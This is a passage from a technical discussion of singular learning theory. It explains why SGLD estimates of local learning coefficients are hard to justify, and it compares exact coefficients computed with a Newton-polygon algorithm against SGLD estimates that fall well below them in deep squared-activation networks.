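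Even a proof that SGLD converges to its equilibrium distribution would not justify the local estimates, because a chain that runs long enough moves to more degenerate minima. With γ = 1 and large n, such a chain would give an estimate of about 300 from either of the enlarged points, so the estimates would not distinguish A from B (derived). To give 337.5 at A, the chain must run long enough to explore the area around A but stop well before it reaches the more degenerate parts of the fibre.

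A useful theorem would therefore have to describe what a chain does in this intermediate time. Hitchcock and Hoogland call for local guarantees of this kind and consider which region a chain effectively explores to be a central open question. A theorem for a bounded weight space would not be enough to explain their results, because their samplers have no hard boundary. Research on optimisation does not provide the needed theorem either. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves that Langevin dynamics lowers the training loss in networks of finite width, but λ depends on how volume scales near a particular minimum.

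### Exact values from other models

Benchmarks for the missing kind of degeneracy need models whose learning coefficients are known exactly and are less than half the codimension. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes exact learning coefficients for any two-parameter model whose loss is comparable to a polynomial.

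The algorithm uses the Newton polygon, which is the smallest convex region that contains the point (i, j) for each term x^i y^j of the loss, along with everything above and to the right of these points. If the diagonal enters this region at (t, t) and the loss is in a suitable form, λ is 1/t. For example, the loss (xy)² has the single point (2, 2), so λ = 1/2. The loss (x + y)² is not in a suitable form. The diagonal enters its region at (1, 1), which would give λ = 1, but in the coordinate x + y the loss is a single square with λ = 1/2. The algorithm finds such changes of coordinates step by step. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that it needs fewer than (p + ½)q steps, where p and q are the degrees of the loss in y and x.

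They applied it to networks that use the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer and square the values between layers. The four entries of the matrix depend on only two parameters. The table compares the exact learning coefficients at the origin with SGLD estimates.

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
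| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The origin is an isolated minimum in all five networks, so half the local codimension is 1 in each (derived). With five layers, the true learning coefficient is more than 40 times smaller than this. If the local formula is correct, no deep linear network of any depth has a gap this large.

SGLD's estimate was too low in every case where it returned a value, including networks whose activations are higher powers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one fixed choice of settings, so the errors show what can happen without tuning, not the best SGLD can do. The length of the run may explain much of the error (derived). In the five-layer network, the loss near the origin is of order 62 in the parameters along most directions. The noise in their runs moves a parameter by about 0.32, and 0.32 to the power 62 is about 10⁻³¹, so a chain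 that stays this close to the origin has almost no excess loss.

The algorithm could also compute the exact LLC of two weights in a larger model, if we freeze all the others and the remaining loss is comparable to a polynomial. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest using such values to test LLC estimates like those for attention heads, but a head in the transformer experiment has thousands of weights.

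Extending exact computation to more parameters is difficult. For complex numbers, algorithms can find the corresponding threshold from the largest root of a certain polynomial. The real threshold also corresponds to a root, but not always the largest, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no way to tell which. The two thresholds can differ even for a simple loss such as x² + y² + z², for which *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* gives a complex threshold of 1 and a real one of 3/2.

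For larger models, exact values have been proved separately for each model class. Aoyagi studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) treats a statistical model that explains correlations between observed variables by a few hidden ones. For general networks with one hidden layer, *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) notes that it is unknown how λ depends on the size of the network. For such networks with one input and one output, an exact formula exists and agrees with a known upper bound. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for local coefficients by restricting the calculation to a convenient part of the neighbourhood. An estimate above such a bound is too high, but an estimate below it could still be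 too high or too low.
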